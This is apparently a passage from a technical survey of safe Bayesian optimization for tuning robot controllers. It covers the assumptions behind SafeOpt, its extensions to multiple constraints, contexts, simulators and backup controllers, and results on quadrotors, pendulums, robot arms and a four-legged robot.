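LoSBO brings back the Lipschitz constant L, which the quadrotor team had removed. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) defend this choice by arguing that control engineers already work with Lipschitz and noise bounds and can interpret them. They suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge the assumptions case by case. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*,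 Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that both bounds are unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm.

The objection is serious for the quadrotor because performance probably falls most steeply near the edge of stability, where a safe search can't measure it, and the team had no accurate simulator. A Lipschitz constant is still easier to discuss than an RKHS norm, because an engineer can at least ask how much worse a flight could get if a gain changed by 0.01.

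### Estimating the norm and the noise

Measurements alone cannot give an upper limit on the norm of J. However many gains are tested on the quadrotor, J could have a narrow spike or pit between them, which could make the norm arbitrarily large. Every method that estimates B from data therefore needs a further assumption to rule this out.

Tokmak and colleagues assume that J resembles randomly generated functions. After each test, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measured scores to within the noise. It calculates their norms, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network makes a separate estimate, which can only make the result more cautious.

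This estimate of B was too low for two of the 200 synthetic functions in a trial. The team also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and none of the 30 tests was unsafe. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, that the whole search is safe, and this bound itself holds only with 99% confidence.

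The theorem also requires the norm of J and the norms of the random functions to come from the same probability distribution. The team admit that this amounts to a prior belief about J. Instead of guessing B, an engineer has to trust the method for generating the random functions. The trial with 200 functions was a fairly easy test of that method, because the test functions were also sums of randomly placed kernels with random weights.

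Their algorithm can also estimate a separate norm for small regions around the tested gains, since J may be much steeper in unsafe regions that the search should never enter. They give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a fixed number at every step. After 100,000 steps, an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 if that number is 0.9999 and grows to 22,000 if it is 1.0001. A norm that covers both cases would be enormous and would make the search needlessly conservative on the stable side.

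*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) presents another way to estimate the norm. It relies on superconvergence, which means that kernel-based approximations improve unusually fast when the target function is smoother than the kernel requires. This extra smoothness is doubtful for a controller whose performance drops sharply at the edge of stability.

The noise assumption can also fail. The usual proofs assume one noise level for all gains and few extreme errors, but a gain that makes the quadrotor oscillate may also make its scores less repeatable. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) allows the noise to vary with the gains and to have frequent extreme values. Its algorithm draws many random samples of the noise for each test and uses the largest as the noise limit for that test. The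 paper includes a safety proof for this method and a trial on a simulated robot arm.

The method requires a known RKHS norm, so it does not solve the problem of choosing B. It also needs a source of noise samples. For a single unknown function, the algorithm draws 508 samples for the first test and 1,185 for the thirtieth when the allowed chance of exceeding the limit and the allowed failure rate of the sampling are both 1%. A quadrotor team could not collect that many by repeating flights, so the samples would have to come from a noise model that the team already trusts.

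## How has the method been extended, and where has it been used since?

SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), the algorithm in the successor paper, separates safety from performance, because a good score had not kept the nonlinear controller from crashing. It maximizes a performance measure f while keeping any number of other quantities, g₁ to g_q, at or above zero. An engineer can constrain anything that can be computed from a flight. To keep the quadrotor at least a metre from a wall, for example, the engineer would define g as the smallest distance to the wall during the flight, minus one metre.

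### One model for each constraint

SafeOpt-MC models performance and each constraint with its own GP, and these can share information if the engineer expects, say, tracking error and rotation to rise together. The algorithm tests a pair of gains only if every constraint passes:

μᵢ(a) − βσᵢ(a) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, q

Performance has no minimum unless the engineer adds one as a constraint, so a slow controller can count as safe. The original threshold did not allow this.

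The candidates for the next flight are again the potential maximizers, which depend on the bounds for f, and the potential expanders, which depend on the bounds for the constraints. The algorithm flies the candidate with the widest gap between its bounds for any single quantity. Suppose one candidate has a gap of 1.2 in performance and 0.4 in rotation, and another has gaps of 0.6 and 1.5. The algorithm flies the second because 1.5 is the largest of the four gaps, even though the first candidate's performance is more uncertain.

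This comparison makes little sense if one gap is in metres and the other in radians per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest dividing each gap by the prior standard deviation of its quantity. A gap of 0.3 metres with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 then becomes 3, and ranks above a gap of 0.5 radians per second with a prior standard deviation of 0.25, which becomes 2.

Extra constraints also widen the confidence bounds that the safety proof requires. A flight with q constraints gives q + 1 measurements, so the information term in the formula for β covers (n − 1)(q + 1) measurements instead of n − 1.

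### Transferring data between conditions

The best gains may change with the flying speed, the weather or the battery level. Contextual SafeOpt treats such a condition as a context z, which it takes as given when it chooses the gains. It multiplies the kernel over gains by a kernel over contexts:

k((a, z), (a′, z′)) = k_a(a, a′) · k_z(z, z′)

The score from one flight then helps predict the score from another only if the two flights have similar gains and similar contexts. If the gains have a correlation of 0.8 and the contexts 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.4.

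The team tried this with the nonlinear controller on a circle of 1 metre radius. They limited the root-mean-square tracking error to 0.2 metres and kept the earlier limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity. At 1 metre per second, the starting controller reacted too slowly, so the quadrotor lagged behind the target and flew too small a circle. The search found a shorter time constant that made the quadrotor follow the circle closely.

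The team then used speed as the context, with a length-scale of 0.25 metres per second. With the Matérn kernel, results for the same gains have a correlation of 0.85 between 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, but only 0.03 between 1.0 and 1.8. The flights at 1 metre per second gave almost no direct information about 1.8, so the team had to raise the speed gradually, each time choosing the highest speed at which the algorithm could already identify safe gains. With β = 2, one noise-free flight at 1 metre per second that cleared every constraint by two prior standard deviations would certify the same gains as safe up to about 1.15 metres per second.

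The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second within both limits. At higher speeds, the tracking error would have exceeded 0.2 metres. Flying the circle at 1.8 metres per second takes more than three times the sideways acceleration needed at 1 metre per second, so the steady tilt is about 18 degrees instead of 6. The aggressive gains that worked best at low speed were unsafe at high speed, where the best time constant was also longer. Berkenkamp and colleagues do not say how many flights this took.

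Their safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no test in any context is unsafe. Separate searches would give a weaker guarantee, since 20 of them with a 1% risk each could add up to a 20% risk. By the same theorem, the algorithm finds nearly the best safely reachable gains for a context after enough visits to it. The required number of visits is calculated without including what the algorithm learns from other contexts, so the theorem does not show how many flights are saved by sharing data between contexts.

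The theorem assumes that at least one pair of gains is already known to be safe for every context that arises. The circle flights met this condition because the team chose the speed. The team can't choose the wind, so a quadrotor may meet a gust for which no gains are known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues would then have the algorithm stop and ask an expert. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) instead falls back on starting settings that must be safe for every task. The machine can then keep running, but someone has to find such settings first, and the quadrotor results suggest that gains that are safe in every context may perform poorly.

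### Learning from a simulator

Multi-task SafeOpt uses tests of a related system, usually a simulator, to narrow the bounds on the real one. Simulated tests are easy to run and can include unsafe gains, which helps to locate the edge of the safe region without damaging hardware. The mathematics resembles that of contexts such as speed. An engineer can measure the difference between two speeds, but there is no such scale for the difference between a simulator and a real aircraft, so the algorithm has to estimate the correlation between them from data.

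For example, suppose the simulator gives some gains a score of 2, in units of the prior standard deviation, the safety threshold is 0, and nobody has flown similar gains. If the correlation between simulated and real scores is ρ, the prediction for the real aircraft has a mean of 2ρ and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound (β = 2) | Chance of an unsafe score |
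|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | −0.73 | 12% |

An algorithm that estimates the correlation at 0.9 will classify these gains as safe, but if the true correlation is 0.5, the test has about a one in eight chance of being unsafe. More simulated tests would not correct the mistake, because only real flights can show how much the simulator differs from reality.

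Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, therefore work with a range of plausible correlations. Their algorithm updates a prior belief about the correlations with the test results and draws random samples from the updated belief. It then widens the confidence bounds until they hold across a chosen share of that belief. If this share is 95% and the bounds for each fixed correlation hold with 95% probability, their theorem guarantees safety with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

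In their experiments, Lübsen and colleagues left out a term that the theorem adds to the multiplier, because it would have made the search too cautious. The term is at least 2‖y‖/s, where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores and s is the noise standard deviation. With 30 scores of about 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this lower bound is about 110, whereas the team started from a constant multiplier of 2. They also adjusted the other settings until an ordinary search without simulator data was safe. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine could not find such settings by trial and error.

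They tested the algorithm on a computer model of the system that synchronizes lasers at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility. For each test of the main model, they ran 15 tests on deliberately inaccurate versions of it. The algorithm found better settings with fewer main tests than a search without the extra data, but it needed more main tests as the inaccuracies grew. Each step took about twice as long to compute as in multi-task optimization that ignores uncertainty about the correlation between the models.

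Using a single correlation for the whole range of gains is another weakness. A simulator that leaves out the AR.Drone's delays could be accurate for mild gains but fail to reproduce the instability at strong ones. The correlation estimated from the safe flights would then be too high for strong gains, where safety depends on it.

Data from related tasks can also help an engineer choose the GP's settings. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2023) learned the prior from such data and selected versions that were cautious enough. They report faster searches on a high-precision motion system without a loss of safety.

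### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt cannot reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one, partly because it assumes that a test cannot be interrupted. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It tests controllers that it cannot certify as safe, monitors the machine and switches to a proven backup controller before anything goes wrong.

GoSafe first searches like SafeOpt. It then starts the machine from other states, such as with a pendulum already leaning, to learn which controllers can recover from which states. Next, it tries controllers from anywhere in the search range. A backup controller takes over if the machine gets close to a state from which no known controller can recover it. If a test finishes without the backup taking over, the tested controller joins the safe set and the ordinary search continues from there.

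This takes many tests. On a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm, GoSafe made 20 ordinary tests and 100 tests from other starting states before it began to look for new regions. It eventually found a second safe region without the pole ever falling, but the best controller there was only slightly better than the best one in the first region. A search that discouraged failures without forbidding them found similar gains within 28 tests in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. It was faster partly because it used a length-scale ten times as long as GoSafe's.

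GoSafe is also impractical for machines with more than about three state variables, because it has to explore the states as well as the gains. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) instead collects backup controllers from its ordinary safe tests. A controller that passed through a state and stayed safe for the rest of the test should also be safe when it takes over in that state, so each safe test supplies a backup for every state it visited.

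During a risky test, GoSafeOpt lets the new controller continue from state x only if its records contain a controller aₛ and a state xₛ such that, for every constraint,

l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ(‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ)

Here l(aₛ) is the lower bound on the constraint under the backup controller, Lₓ limits how fast the constraint can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements. If the lower bound is 0.3, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.05, the backup takes over when the machine is more than 0.10 from every recorded state.

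The engineer therefore has to supply a Lipschitz constant again, along with a limit on the machine's movement. The constraint must also apply to each moment separately, as a limit on angular velocity does. A constraint on the quadrotor's original score would not qualify, because the score adds up penalties over five seconds and a backup cannot undo those already counted. Another difficulty is that the AR.Drone's on-board controller has internal states that the team could not measure. Two flights with identical measurements could therefore continue differently, and a backup that worked in one might fail in the other.

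Sukhija and colleagues first tried GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm that had two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region where it started and barely improved on the initial controller, while GoSafeOpt found a nearly optimal controller in the other region. Over 20 runs of 200 tests each, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's tests were safe, so about four of the 4,000 were unsafe. These failures happened during the part of the search that resembles SafeOpt, so the backups did not cause them.

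### Tuning many gains

The quadrotor's grid had 100 values for each of two gains, or 10,000 combinations. With 100 values per gain, three gains would give a million combinations and six would give a trillion. If calculating the bounds took a microsecond per combination, a trillion combinations would take more than 11 days before every test.

In 2017, Duivenvoorden and colleagues replaced the grid with a particle swarm. The particles are candidate gains that move through the search range, each drawn towards the best candidate it has found and the best that any particle has found. The moves use only the GP's predictions, so they require computation but no flights. The GP's lower bound still determines which gains are safe to test. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the approach as heuristic. A swarm can miss good candidates or useful expanders that a full grid would include, so the guarantee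 of finding the safely reachable optimum no longer applies.

A swarm also doesn't reduce the shortage of data. In the earlier example with a length-scale of 0.05, the first flight certified about 0.6% of the search range for two gains, but with six gains and the same settings it would certify about 0.000004%. The search can still make progress if performance changes slowly with most of the gains, but the engineer must know this beforehand and choose longer length-scales. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes another approach, in which researchers compress many parameters into a few and search over those.

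### Results on other machines

The extensions have a clean record in the hardware experiments with published counts, but the teams defined an unsafe test in different ways.

| Source | Machine | Gains | Tests | What counted as unsafe | Unsafe tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Pendulum on a rotating arm | 2 | More than 120 per run | Pole or arm more than 90 degrees from its reference position | 0 |
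| Sukhija and colleagues | Robot arm | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | Coming too close to a wall | 0 |
| Widmer and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 6 | 50 | Joint errors above a set limit | 0 |

On the robot arm, GoSafeOpt found better gains than the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt, and neither method ran an unsafe test. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have done better only because it searched more widely. For two of the three gains, the best value was at the top of the permitted range, 20% above the manufacturer's setting, so even better values may lie outside the range.

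*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used a contextual version of GoSafeOpt to tune the controller of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The context was five numbers describing the gait: the share of each stride that a foot spends on the ground, the duration of the gait, and the timing of three legs relative to the fourth. Starting from roughly hand-tuned gains, the algorithm found good gains for trotting and crawling. It also produced reasonable gains for two gaits it had not trained on, including the pronk, in which the robot jumps with all four legs at once.

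These results are not fully independent of the original work. All three teams included researchers from ETH Zürich, where Berkenkamp and Krause worked on the quadrotor, and Krause co-wrote the papers on the robot arm and the four-legged robot. *Bayesian Optimization Meets Hybrid Zero Dynamics* (2022), which shares no authors with the quadrotor paper, tunes a controller for two-legged walking under safety constraints. The tuning starts in a detailed simulation, where early mistakes can't damage the robot. *Safe risk averse bayesian optimization for controller tuning* (Koenig et al., 2023) compares safe tuning with the built-in automatic tuner of a system used in semiconductor manufacturing.

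Safe methods are one branch of Bayesian optimization in robotics. The 2024 review of legged locomotion lists seven studies that tuned controllers with Bayesian optimization, and mentions safe exploration in the real world only for the Go1 study. A 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers or robots on hardware. That total includes searches with no safety guarantee, so it doesn't measure how often engineers use SafeOpt and its successors. Stenger and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard test problems for control. They have started a small collection, TuneControl, so that researchers can compare algorithms on the same tasks.
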